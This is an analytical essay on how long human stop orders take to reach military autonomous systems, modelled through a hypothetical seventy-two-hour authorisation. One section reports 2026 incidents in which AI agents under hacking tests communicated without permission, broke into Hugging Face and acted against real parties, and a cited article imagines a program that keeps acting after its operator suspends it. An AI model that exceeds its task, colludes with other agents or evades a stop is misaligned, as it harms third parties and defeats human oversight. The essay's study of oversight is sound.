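# Human override delay in military autonomous systems, and the case of a seventy-two-hour authorisation procedure

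## How humans supervise autonomous weapons, and what override delay means

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Engaging a target means applying force to it. With many such weapons, a person can still intervene after activation. An override is a human order that stops, suspends or changes what the system is doing. Override delay, or override latency, is the time from the start of a fault until a human stop order takes effect.

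Suppose a commander sends an armed autonomous system to patrol a stretch of front, and on the first morning she sees it choosing civilian lorries as targets. To halt it, she needs authorisation from a higher headquarters, which takes seventy-two hours, and the system remains permitted to fire in the meantime.

The case is hypothetical, and no known public document describes a fielded weapon with a seventy-two-hour override. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. The imagined procedure is still worth studying because it isolates the delay that occurs when a commander has seen a fault and decided what to do but lacks permission, apart from any delay caused by sensors, software or radio links.

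### In, on and out of the loop

Military and legal writers usually describe human supervision by a person's place in a decision loop. With a human in the loop, the system uses force only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system uses force by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares this arrangement to an insurance policy in case something goes wrong. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition of a human-out-of-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force without any human input or interaction.

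Noel Sharkey set out a finer scale in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), when he chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Its five levels run from full human control to none. The table follows the slightly modified version in Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*

| Level | Division of work | Human's place | Real example |
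|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | In the loop | Brimstone missile, laser-guided mode |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | In the loop | Avengers, a Ukrainian targeting platform |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | In the loop | SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun |
| L4 | A program selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can abort | On the loop | Phalanx ship-defence gun, automatic mode |
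| L5 | A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation | Out of the loop | Landmine |

Two of these examples fit loosely. Avengers is software that finds targets but does not fire at them. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, people validate the targets and allocate the munitions. The ICRC treats such decision aids separately from autonomous weapons. A landmine may contain no computer program, but the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a sensor reading sets them off and the person who laid them does not know who or what will trigger them.

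The same weapon can also operate at more than one level. An early version of the British Brimstone missile worked only in an autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement for the Afghanistan campaign. In 2007 the Royal Air Force therefore issued an urgent requirement for laser guidance, so that a person could pick the target. In its autonomous mode, the missile searches for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator has marked out. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case, but they conclude that the missile, not its user, in effect makes the targeting decision. Phalanx also changes level. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that a person normally controls the gun directly and switches on the automatic mode when there are more incoming threats than a human can track. A supervisor therefore has to know which mode a weapon is in, as well as which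 weapon it is.

Sharkey rejects every level from L3 down, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini, who adapted his scale, would allow L3 for targets that people chose at the planning stage and L4 for purely defensive weapons such as Phalanx. The two versions also word L4 differently, which matters more for override delay. In Sharkey's original, the human has "restricted time to veto" an attack, while in the adapted version the human "retains the power to override", with no mention of time. The commander in the opening case therefore meets the adapted wording, even though her override takes three days. But Amoroso and Tamburrini would be unlikely to accept her procedure, because they also hold that human control must work as a fail-safe, preventing a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians.

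Horowitz, whose former Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on these weapons, would drop terms such as "human in the loop". He thinks they imply continuous human oversight of each engagement, which even today's conventional weapons do not have. He considers an informed human decision before the use of force to be what matters. He imagines an air-to-air missile that finds its own target where communications have failed. Nobody can overrule it after launch, but the commander who authorised force and the operator who chose to fire are both accountable.

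That is a good answer to the question of responsibility, but it does less to provide a fail-safe. A missile is in the air only briefly, so the period in which nobody can correct a mistake is short, and commanders have long accepted such a period in other guided weapons. A system that patrols for days is harder to defend on the same grounds. The decision to launch it may have been sound, but the targets may be wrong a day later, and a commander who cannot halt it cannot prevent the mistake, despite being accountable for it.

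### Start authority and stop authority

The commander's difficulty is clearer if we distinguish start authority, the power to permit a system to use force, from stop authority, the power to halt a system that already has permission. Firlej and Taeihagh draw much the same distinction between an "engagement role" and an "intervention role". In their typology, a human in the loop holds both roles, while a human on the loop keeps the intervention role and the system takes over engagement.

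A delay in starting a weapon leaves it idle, but a delay in stopping it leaves it running. At L1 to L3, the attack doesn't happen while an officer hesitates or the officer's request sits unanswered in a queue. At L4, the attack goes ahead if the officer hesitates. An army might reasonably require legal advice and a senior signature before it activates a new weapon, and if this takes three days, it loses three days' use of the weapon. If the army requires the same steps to halt the weapon, the problem that prompted the halt continues for three more days.

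Leaving a weapon idle can be dangerous. A ship that must wait for permission to fire while a missile approaches may be lost, which is why Phalanx has an automatic mode. A mistaken or forged stop order could also strip a unit of its defences during an attack. That risk justifies controlling who may give the order and checking that it is genuine, but it does not explain why the check should take days.

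Stop authority is still needed when a person has chosen the target, because the situation can change after the decision. Someone who approved a strike on a building may then see a family walk into it. Sharkey asks for a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly even at L1, where the human has full knowledge of the target area.

### Time to think and time to stop

Two of Sharkey's conditions for meaningful control concern time. One sets a minimum, because the operator needs enough time before an attack to deliberate on the target, whether the attack is necessary and the harm it may do to others. The other sets a maximum on how long a stop may take, because the operator also needs a means to suspend or abort the attack rapidly.

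The case for the minimum is psychological. Sharkey distinguishes fast, automatic reasoning from slow, deliberate reasoning, and argues that pressure to decide quickly disrupts the slow kind. When people reason automatically, they build a coherent story from the evidence in view and ignore what is missing. In one of his examples, a man firing a rifle looks like a hostile fighter, but a look around shows that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. Hurried operators are also more likely to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias.

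A policy can meet either requirement and fail the other. An approval screen may have an excellent abort button but give the operator only two seconds per target. The seventy-two-hour procedure has the opposite defect, because it gives headquarters plenty of time to deliberate, but only after the weapon has begun to fire. The procedure could fairly be called careful, but to protect civilians, the weapon would have to hold its fire while headquarters deliberated.

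Human control also depends on the length of the veto window, the time a system leaves a person to object before it acts. Firlej and Taeihagh compare two imaginary weapons that both choose their own specific targets. Nobody can override Weapon A once it has selected a target. Weapon B's operator can override it, but only within a very limited time. They ask whether a human really controls Weapon B, and they stress that the answer depends on the conditions in which the operator can actually use her power. One condition is that her own delay, plus that of everyone and everything between her and the weapon, must fit within the time available.

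### The latency sum and the harm window

Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, list several things that affect how quickly a person can take control of an automated system. The latency of the connection matters, especially when the supervisor is remote. So does the ease with which she can recognise a situation that needs intervention, and the ease with which she can turn from observer into actor. Their list covers machine learning systems of every kind, from social media bots to weapons, and it leaves out permission. A military chain of command may add that step, and the machine also needs time to carry out an order it has received. Written out in sequence, the delay is:

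**L = notice + decide + authorise + transmit + comply**

L is the override latency, and each term is a length of time:

- *Notice* runs from the start of the fault until a person recognises it.
- *Decide* is the time that person takes to conclude that the system should stop.
- *Authorise* is the wait for permission, and it is zero if the person who decides also holds stop authority.
- *Transmit* is the time the order takes to reach the system. If the link has failed, this term has no upper limit.
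- *Comply* lasts from receipt of the order until the system has actually ceased the action.

Override delay starts when the fault occurs, so if nobody notices a fault for an hour, that hour counts towards the delay.

Against L stands the harm window, W: the time from the start of the fault until harm that cannot be undone. An override is in time only if

**L < W**

This sum is a simplification, not any army's official standard. It assumes that the steps follow one another. If an officer requests permission while still deciding, the two steps overlap and the true delay is somewhat shorter. The override delay and the harm window also vary. Operators notice some faults at once and others late, and a cautious planner would compare a slow override with a short harm window, since comparing averages can hide many failures. W also refers only to the first irreversible harm. A system that strikes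 repeatedly opens a new window with each wrong target, so an order that comes too late for the first victims may still save later ones.

In an invented example, an operator takes 40 seconds to notice a fault and 20 seconds to decide. Permission takes 30 minutes, transmission 2 seconds and compliance 8 seconds. The total delay, L, is 1,870 seconds, or about 31 minutes. If the harm window is 10 minutes, the override comes about 21 minutes too late.

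If the army spent heavily on better screens, training and radios and halved every term except permission, it would save 35 seconds. Halving the wait for permission instead would save 15 minutes, but L would still be just over 16 minutes, which is too long. The override succeeds only if permission takes less than 8 minutes and 50 seconds. If the operator may stop the system without permission, L falls to 70 seconds.

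L can never be shorter than its longest term, so if a single step outlasts the harm window, no improvement to the other four can make the override arrive in time. That step may be the human's reaction for a gun firing at incoming missiles, or the radio link for a drone under jamming. In the commander's case it is authorisation, which takes seventy-two hours, so the seconds and minutes in the other terms add very little to L.

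## What can happen during a seventy-two-hour authorisation

### Six offices in turn

A request can take seventy-two hours even if nobody is lazy or careless. Suppose the commander who saw her system targeting civilian lorries reports it at 08:00 on Monday. Her army requires six offices to agree before anyone halts the system, and each office takes twelve hours to pass the file on. The offices below are invented, but a sensible headquarters might ask any of their questions.

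| Office | Question | Finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Brigade operations | Is the report accurate? | Monday 20:00 |
| Division operations | Who covers the gap if the system stops? | Tuesday 08:00 |
| Technical office | Is this a software fault or a bad setting? | Tuesday 20:00 |
| Legal adviser | Were the lorries lawful targets? | Wednesday 08:00 |
| Security office | Is the request genuine? | Wednesday 20:00 |
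| Theatre headquarters | Does the general agree? | Thursday 08:00 |

The system keeps its permission to fire throughout. Even if the army's lawyer concludes by Wednesday morning that the lorries are civilian, the system can keep attacking them for another day, because only the last office can order the halt.

Long approval chains exist in defence ministries. In 2015 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined how the Department of Defense reviews the documents that weapons-buying programmes must produce. The reviews could involve up to 56 organisations at eight levels, and they accounted for about half of the time needed to complete the documents. A chain of six offices would be short by comparison, but reviewing purchase documents is a different task from approving a stop order, so these figures don't show how long approving a stop order would take.

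Much of each twelve-hour stage is probably waiting. If an office needs one hour to answer its question, and the file spends the other eleven in a queue or waiting for a meeting, the six offices do six hours of work in three days. Sending the file to all six at once would cut the total from 72 hours to 12. If the offices also put it ahead of their other work, they could answer all six questions in one hour.

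Parallel review doesn't always work so neatly. The lawyer may need the technical office's findings before she can begin, in which case the review needs two rounds and takes 24 hours. The slowest office also sets the pace for everyone. Suppose review times average twelve hours but vary at random, following an exponential distribution, in which many reviews are quick and a few are very long. The average time for the slowest of six independent reviews is then

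**12 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 29.4 hours**

That is still much shorter than 72 hours, but more than twice what a planner would estimate by assuming that every office takes exactly its average time.

Each office must also be reachable. If each answers with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all six answer is 0.95 to the sixth power, or 73.5%. In more than a quarter of cases, at least one office fails to answer and the request stalls. Sending the file out in parallel does not help, since the army still needs all six signatures. If each office had a deputy who was also reachable with probability 0.95, independently of the principal, each office would answer 99.75% of the time and all six would answer 98.5% of the time.

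The result changes far more if the army lets any one of the six order the stop. The request then fails only when all six are unreachable, which on the same assumptions happens about once in 64 million attempts. That figure is unrealistic, because a public holiday or a broken network can make several offices unreachable at once. In the extreme case, where the six are always reachable or unreachable together, a request succeeds 95% of the time under either rule. Shared failures therefore make the all-six rule somewhat more reliable than 73.5%, and the any-one rule much less reliable than it would be if the offices failed independently.

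### Wrong actions before the stop

The number of wrong actions that a faulty system takes while headquarters deliberates is, on average, its rate of wrong actions multiplied by the delay:

**N = r × D**

| Rate of wrong actions | 72 hours | 12 hours | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every six hours | 12 | 2 | 0.17 |
| One every ten minutes | 432 | 72 | 6 |
| One every minute | 4,320 | 720 | 60 |

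If the commander's system attacks one civilian lorry every six hours, it attacks twelve before Thursday morning. Parallel review would reduce that to two. A one-hour stop would end most such incidents before the next attack.

The rate in the formula includes only wrong actions. A system with a low error rate can still take many of them if it acts often. For example, a system that acts once a minute and gets one action in a hundred wrong will take a wrong action about every 100 minutes, or about 43 in 72 hours.

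The calculation leaves out whatever the system did before the commander noticed the fault. It also assumes that the rate is constant and that only the stop order ends the fault. These assumptions often fail for real weapons. A drone that carries four missiles cannot make 432 attacks without reloading, although a ground crew unaware of the fault could reload it several times in three days. The rate may fall as drivers learn to avoid the road. It may also be higher than anyone at the front can see. If ten vehicles run the same faulty software and each takes one wrong action every ten minutes, they will take 4,320 wrong actions in 72 hours, and a commander who can see only one vehicle will underestimate the total tenfold.

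### The chance of stopping in time

For some faults, the chance that the stop arrives before the first irreversible harm is more useful than a count of wrong actions, which treats them all alike. The harm window closes when that first irreversible harm occurs.

That chance depends on how harm windows vary. A simple assumption is that they follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*. The risk of irreversible harm in the next hour is then always the same, however long the fault has already lasted. For an override latency of *L*, the chance of stopping in time is

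**P(L < W) = exp(−L/m)**

With a mean harm window of 24 hours and a delay of 72 hours, the chance that the stop succeeds is exp(−72/24), or about 5%. With a delay of one hour, it is about 96%. The next table adds mean windows of one hour, which is closer to the case of a weapon among possible targets, and 30 days.

| Mean harm window | Stop after 72 hours | Stop after 12 hours | Stop after 1 hour |
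|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Practically 0% | Practically 0% | 37% |
| 24 hours | 5% | 61% | 96% |
| 30 days | 90% | 98% | 99.9% |

These percentages include only the wait for permission in the override latency, so they slightly overstate how well the procedure works. They are also valid only if every office answers. If one office's failure to answer is enough to block the stop until it is too late, the 90% in the bottom row must be multiplied by the 73.5% chance of reaching all six, which gives about 66%.

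The average window of 24 hours can be misleading. Under an exponential distribution, half of all windows are shorter than about 17 hours, and a few very long ones raise the mean to 24. The slow procedure succeeds only in the 5% of windows that last at least three times the average. If every window lasted exactly 24 hours, it would never succeed.

Fixed deadlines are common, such as a convoy's departure or a ship's arrival in port. The exponential formula does not apply in these cases, and a planner can compare the delay with the deadline instead. The formula suits harm that depends on chance encounters, such as a patrolling system meeting a civilian vehicle, but only if traffic is about as heavy by night as by day.

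A planner can also start from a required success rate and calculate the longest acceptable delay. To stop the system in time in 95% of cases, the delay must be no more than about 5% of the mean harm window. That allows 74 minutes for a 24-hour mean and about 37 hours for a 30-day mean. The seventy-two-hour procedure would meet the 95% standard only for tasks whose harm windows average 58 days or more.

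### Tasks with long and short windows

Some military tasks give people weeks to correct a mistake. Software that reorders spare parts for a depot might order too many tyres for a month before the surplus causes problems, and a clerk can cancel the order or return the tyres. A system that plans next year's maintenance can be wrong for even longer. Harm in these cases builds slowly and people can reverse most of it, so a three-day review adds little risk.

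Not all logistics is safe, however. A computer that diverts blood from a field hospital, or ammunition from a unit under attack, can cause deaths within hours. Eurasia Review's opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* imagines a system with authority to redirect military shipments. An operator finds that its data are unreliable and suspends that authority while the shipments can still be reversed. The main screen acknowledges her order, and she believes that the problem is over. But a second program, working on the system's behalf through another service, keeps changing shipments past the last moment when anyone could safely cancel them.

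The article concludes that no single number of seconds can prove control, and that each use of a system needs a response time based on its own hazards. That seems right, and it counts against a uniform seventy-two-hour rule as much as a uniform ten-second rule. An army that applied one procedure to both tyre orders and armed patrols would have chosen a delay without considering the possible harm in each case.

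Most weapons leave little time to correct a fault, since nobody can reverse a strike on people. The time available also depends on the surroundings. An armed sentry system in an empty, fenced zone might run with a fault for weeks without harming anyone, while the same system beside a busy road could kill someone in the first minute. But the longer window depends on people staying away, which the army does not fully control, so planners who rely on it should account for cases such as a family cutting through the fence to escape the fighting.

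### Two incidents with AI agents in 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026, neither involving a weapon, provide real times to compare with the invented ones. In both, AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks during tests of their hacking ability. AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision.

In July, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. It also let in investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them joined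 the attack. Hugging Face (2026) reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, the last of them on 13 July. These accounts give the following sequence, in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert reaches OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert; OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
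| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain confidential data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access; many of their runs end |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
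| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert about other agent activity reaches OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last related version of the main model |

Suppose somebody had noticed the first command on Hugging Face's servers at once and asked for permission to stop the agents. Under a seventy-two-hour procedure, permission would have come on the afternoon of 14 July, about 26 hours after the last recovered action. OpenAI reports that the agents went from that kind of foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Even the twelve-hour parallel review would have ended at about the time they gained that access, whereas a one-hour stop would have halted them near the start.

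The answer is different if the clock starts when the agents reached the internet. They first obtained Hugging Face's data 76 and a half hours later. A seventy-two-hour procedure that began as soon as they reached the internet would have finished four and a half hours before that. It would still have been too late for another victim, because on 9 July, after only 32 hours, agents were already running their own code in software that a customer of a third company had placed online. The length of a harm window depends on which event counts as the start of the fault and whose harm counts, and an organisation that decides this after an incident can make almost any procedure look adequate.

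Permission was not the main cause of delay, since eight days passed between the first commands on Hugging Face's servers and the alert of 19 July. The attack had faded a week before that alert, after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended then, and OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack, so the timing is not evidence that human oversight stopped it.

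The alert of 27 June is more troubling, because staff noticed something and decided against a stop. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. A stop in June might not have prevented the attack in July, which came from later test runs and used a different weakness. But the episode shows that a prompt alert is of little use if the person who receives it misjudges how serious it is.

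On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to get from the alert to the first stops. Staff had to investigate in that time, and it would be very quick for the six offices. Throughout those hours, the agents kept extending their access inside OpenAI's own systems. At 17:34, three minutes before the stops began, agents completed a challenge from the test.

The Hugging Face attack also gives a real rate to compare with the invented ones. Its 17,600 actions took place over about 108 hours, including preparation before the agents got in, an average of 2.7 actions a minute. At that pace, agents would take nearly 11,800 actions in 72 hours. One action a minute, the fastest rate in the exposure table, is therefore modest for many agents working at once. However, most of the actions in the attack were small steps in one intrusion, so the 72-hour total should not be read as a count of separate harms.

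The second incident took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, all between 25 and 28 July.

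On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. The team running the exercise began examining the agent's activity within minutes. Staff had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

A stop within an hour is impressive, but it came after up to three days in which nobody had noticed anything. The institute had general security monitoring but no system for watching the exercise live. The total delay from the first unsanctioned action was between 2 and 3.5 days. That is close to the length of the imagined authorisation, though almost none of it was spent waiting for permission. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, and it partly credits people outside the institute, including a software maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code.

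If the institute had also needed seventy-two hours to get permission, its agents could have continued until 31 July. They had taken nineteen actions in about three days, so at the same rate they would have taken about nineteen more. This estimate is rough because most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent.

The people in these two incidents had an easier decision than the commander does. When OpenAI or AISI stops a test, it loses some data and computing time, but nobody is left undefended. In the military case, too, software can do damage quickly and the damage is hard to notice. Organisations had warnings about both problems. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), recalls exercises IST held in April and June 2025, in which participants worked through an urgent loss of control at an AI laboratory. The exercises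 showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

An office assumed to be reachable 95% of the time on average could answer nearly always on weekdays and much less often on Sundays. That lower rate would apply to a fault that starts on a Saturday and still needs an answer the next day. At Hugging Face, the intruders spread through the company's systems over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

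### What a slow review can prevent

The six offices would be right to worry about forged or mistaken stop orders. The commander sees only part of the battlefield, and the lorries she takes for civilian may be carrying enemy troops. Even a stop order given in good faith may, at the wrong moment, expose soldiers who were relying on the system to guard a road.

How long a review is worth depends on how often stop requests are mistaken and how much a mistaken stop costs. Let *p* be the share of requests that are sound, *r* the rate at which a faulty system takes wrong actions, and *C* the harm from one mistaken stop, measured in wrong actions. If the army grants every request at once, mistaken stops cost it (1 − *p*)*C* per request on average. If it reviews each request for *D* hours while the system keeps running, and the review catches every mistake, the wait costs *p* × *r* × *D*. The review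 does less harm than granting every request only if

**D < (1 − p)C / (p × r)**

Suppose half of all requests are sound and a mistaken stop does as much harm as six wrong actions. For a system that takes one wrong action every six hours, a review of up to 36 hours is justified. At one wrong action every ten minutes, the limit is one hour, and at one a minute it is six minutes.

At the ten-minute rate, a seventy-two-hour review would be worthwhile only if a mistaken stop were as bad as 432 wrong actions. If only one request in ten is sound, the figure drops to 48. Those numbers are conceivable for a ship's last defence against missiles, since a mistaken stop during an attack could kill hundreds of people, but hard to believe for a patrol that human soldiers could replace for an afternoon. The comparison also assumes that the system must keep running during the review. An army that suspends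 it first avoids most of the harm from waiting but has to accept the harm caused by the system's absence.

Each additional office adds less protection than the one before. Suppose each office independently detects nine forged requests out of ten. One office lets through 10% of forgeries, two let through 1%, and six let through one in a million. The last four offices together reduce the risk by less than one percentage point, and in a serial procedure they add 48 hours. That reduction might be worthwhile against an enemy who can try repeatedly, but only if the later offices check independently. They may not, because an officer who sees four signatures on a form has good reason to assume that somebody has already checked the request.

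Evidence from weapons buying gives some support to that doubt. Most of the programme managers in GAO's study felt that the reviews added high value to only 10% of the documents. These managers are not neutral judges, since their own work was under review, and GAO describes an efficient process of documentation and oversight as a key control against wasteful spending. It wanted a better balance and did not propose abolishing review.

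The case for slow review is much stronger when the decision is whether to restart a system. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI had a rebuilt version of the compromised service running within hours. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, before the incident response leaders understood how extensively the agents were communicating with one another. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents were on the public internet. Three more days of investigation might have uncovered the problem, and would have paused testing for that time. After the attack came to light, OpenAI began approving restarts one workload at a time.

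## Systems that need human approval before they fire

Weapons with a human in the loop do not fire until somebody approves it, the same rule that applies to OpenAI's restarts after the attack. If approval is late, the weapons stay idle.

### From detection to firing

An approval usually comes near the end of a longer sequence:

1. **Detect.** A sensor picks up an object.
2. **Identify.** Software or an operator works out what the object is.
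3. **Nominate.** Somebody, or a program, proposes it as a target.
4. **Check.** Staff ask whether the law permits an attack and how many civilians it might harm.
5. **Approve.** A person with start authority says yes or no.
6. **Fire.** The operator or the weapon carries out the attack.

One soldier at a screen may do several of these steps in a few seconds, while a headquarters may spread them over days and dozens of people. The weapon or its sensors can keep tracking the target during the wait, but the weapon must not fire. Its designers also have to decide what happens when nobody answers a request. The human is in the loop if the request lapses, but has only a chance to veto if the weapon fires after a minute without an answer, regardless of how the system is labelled.

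Waiting has another cost, because the information behind an approval gets older. Suppose that a mobile rocket launcher stays in one place for six hours on average, and that the length of its stays follows an exponential distribution. The chance that it is still there *T* hours after the last sighting is

**P(still there) = exp(−T/6)**

The chance falls from 92% after half an hour to about six in a million after 72 hours. A bridge will still be there after three days, but the traffic on it changes every minute, so a check for civilians goes out of date much faster than a check of the target's position. An approval should therefore have an expiry time, and somebody should look again just before the attack.

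### Iron Dome and decisions in seconds

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, completes the sequence very quickly. DW's *How Israel's air defense system works* reports that the system detects a rocket in seconds, and that residents may have 15 to 90 seconds to reach safety, depending on how far they live from Gaza. A control centre calculates the rocket's path. According to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*, the system separates rockets that threaten populated areas from those that will fall on open ground, to save interceptors. Software therefore does most of the identifying and nominating.

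Iron Dome's operators decide whether to launch. The Washington Times (2024), drawing on a 2017 article in a US Army journal, cites Iron Dome as a system with a human in the loop. An operator told Israel Today that soldiers must choose "in a flash" which rockets to take down, and a soldier presses the firing switch. Israel Defense's *The Dome vs. the Qassam* describes most of the interception process as automatic, but adds that operators sometimes launch more than one interceptor at a rocket. So the operators' real choices seem to be whether to fire and how many interceptors to use. This evidence comes from journalists and a serving soldier, not from published operating procedures, and it does not show how often operators reject the computer's proposal.

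In a hypothetical case, a rocket will land 60 seconds after launch. Detection and calculation take 5 seconds and the interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach the rocket, which leaves 30 seconds for approval. If ten such rockets arrive together and one operator handles them in turn, she has an average of three seconds to approve each interception, which is hardly enough time to question the calculation behind it.

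Three seconds may still be acceptable here. Nobody is aboard a rocket, so a mistaken launch usually only wastes an interceptor, whereas people on the ground may die if an operator mistakenly refuses to fire. But wasted interceptors still matter. By CSIS's figures, a battery has three or four launchers with up to 20 interceptors each, or 60 to 80 in all, so a full battery firing two at every rocket could engage only 30 to 40 rockets before reloading. The Israel Today interview shows that operators worry about this, because ammunition spent on a stray rocket cannot be used on one heading towards a town.

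A longer missile flight does not always give the approver much more time to decide. Arrow, another Israeli system, intercepts ballistic missiles from as far away as Iran and Yemen. In Ynetnews' *'There are nights we'll never forget'*, a commander at its interception centre says people don't realise how much the system depends on human input. According to a summary of the article in Daily Alert, one person makes the final decision on whether to intercept. A missile can reach Israel within ten minutes, but Arrow 3, the version for distant, high-altitude threats, needs a launch decision within seconds. Detecting the missile and assessing the threat take up part of the flight, and the interceptor must launch early enough to reach its target.

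### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

Seventy-two hours is also a common period in military air planning. US commanders organise a large air campaign through air tasking orders, each of which assigns aircraft to missions for a set period, normally 24 hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Air Operations* (2019) describes a 72-hour cycle, from the commander's objectives to the start of the missions, as "fairly standard", and gives 72 to 96 hours as the normal planning cycle. The U.S. Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle* gives a wider range of 44 to 96 hours for developing an order, with detailed planning generally starting 72 hours before the missions.

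The method remains in use. A manual for all the US services (U.S. Marine Corps et al., 2024) still refers readers to *Joint Air Operations* and makes the air headquarters responsible for producing the tasking order. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) also has a six-phase air tasking cycle, from strategy to assessment.

In the American version, the air commander issues a directive three days before the missions. National agencies, higher headquarters and the commands in the field nominate targets, and a targeting team removes those that don't fit the directive and ranks the rest. There are seldom enough aircraft for every target, so the team draws a line under the last one the aircraft will probably reach. A board typically reviews the list before the joint force commander, or a representative, approves it about two days before the missions. Planners then match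 each target with weapons and aiming points, consider the danger to civilians, and arrange refuelling and protection against air defences. They send out the order the day before the missions.

The headquarters prepares several orders at once, each a day behind the last, so it can issue a new order every day even though each takes three days to prepare. This overlap also makes the cycle quite different from the commander's case, where the file passed through six offices and spent most of its time in queues. The Air Force attributes the length of its cycle to physical constraints, and much of the planning is necessary for a large force to fly safely.

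The tasking cycle is the closest real match to the seventy-two-hour procedure, but it governs starting attacks rather than stopping them. A target nominated on Monday may not be attacked until Thursday.

Commanders don't have to wait three days to attack an urgent target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the air headquarters to respond to changes while an order is under way. The headquarters can redirect aircraft, before take-off or in flight, because of a pilot's report, an assessment of earlier damage or the discovery of a target that will soon disappear. The air commander may delegate this power to mission commanders on the ground or in the air, who must notify the headquarters of every redirected mission. According to the Marine Corps manual, the air commander may also give radar aircraft and ground control centres some or all of the authority to engage targets. An air support centre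 may receive authority to launch aircraft waiting on alert to help ground troops.

Redirecting an aircraft takes it off its planned target, so the same power can halt a strike, and calling off a strike need not take the three days spent planning it. One possible source of delay is that some aircraft appear in the order only for coordination and remain under another commander, so the air headquarters needs the approval of that commander or the joint force commander to redirect them. *Joint Air Operations* therefore calls for commanders to set up, before operations begin, the procedures for changing missions.

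### Target approval over Kosovo

During NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, some of the alliance's 19 member governments reviewed proposed targets and objected to those they considered too dangerous for civilians or too provocative. In Washington, the most sensitive targets went to the president for approval. GAO concluded in a 2001 report that the need to keep the alliance together had led commanders to depart from their own doctrine.

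These reviews had a good purpose. Losing a member's support over one bombing might have left the alliance unable to continue the campaign, and elected leaders could reasonably want a say in attacks on a capital city. But additional reviewers could not correct an error they all shared. On 7 May, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the site, believing it was a Yugoslav military supply office. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that July that the reviews had missed the mistake because the databases did not show the embassy's current location.

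A junior intelligence officer had questioned the location before the attack. He was one person doubting a strike that had passed all its reviews, and it went ahead. The approval chain needed a way to hold the target as soon as someone raised a credible doubt, even if nobody could yet prove it.

### Approving a weapon, a mission and a shot

The word "approval" covers decisions of very different sizes, and people who complain about slow approval do not always mean the same one.

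| Decision | Question | Example of time allowed | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fielding a weapon | May units use this type of weapon at all? | About 10 days for a legal review of a US counter-drone weapon | Units do without the weapon |
| Approving a mission | May this force attack this target or patrol this area? | About 72 hours in a planned US air campaign | The target or area waits |
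| Approving a shot | May the weapon fire now? | Seconds for Iron Dome | The weapon holds its fire |

An army may take months to decide whether to field a weapon and still let a soldier approve each shot in a second. Senior US officials, for example, review the development and fielding of certain autonomous weapons, not each shot.

This distinction matters for a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in 2026. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, the memorandum is dated 28 September and was released publicly on 2 October. It requires approval authorities to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks, so an official who leaves a request unanswered must consider the danger to an undefended base as well as the danger of approving a faulty weapon.

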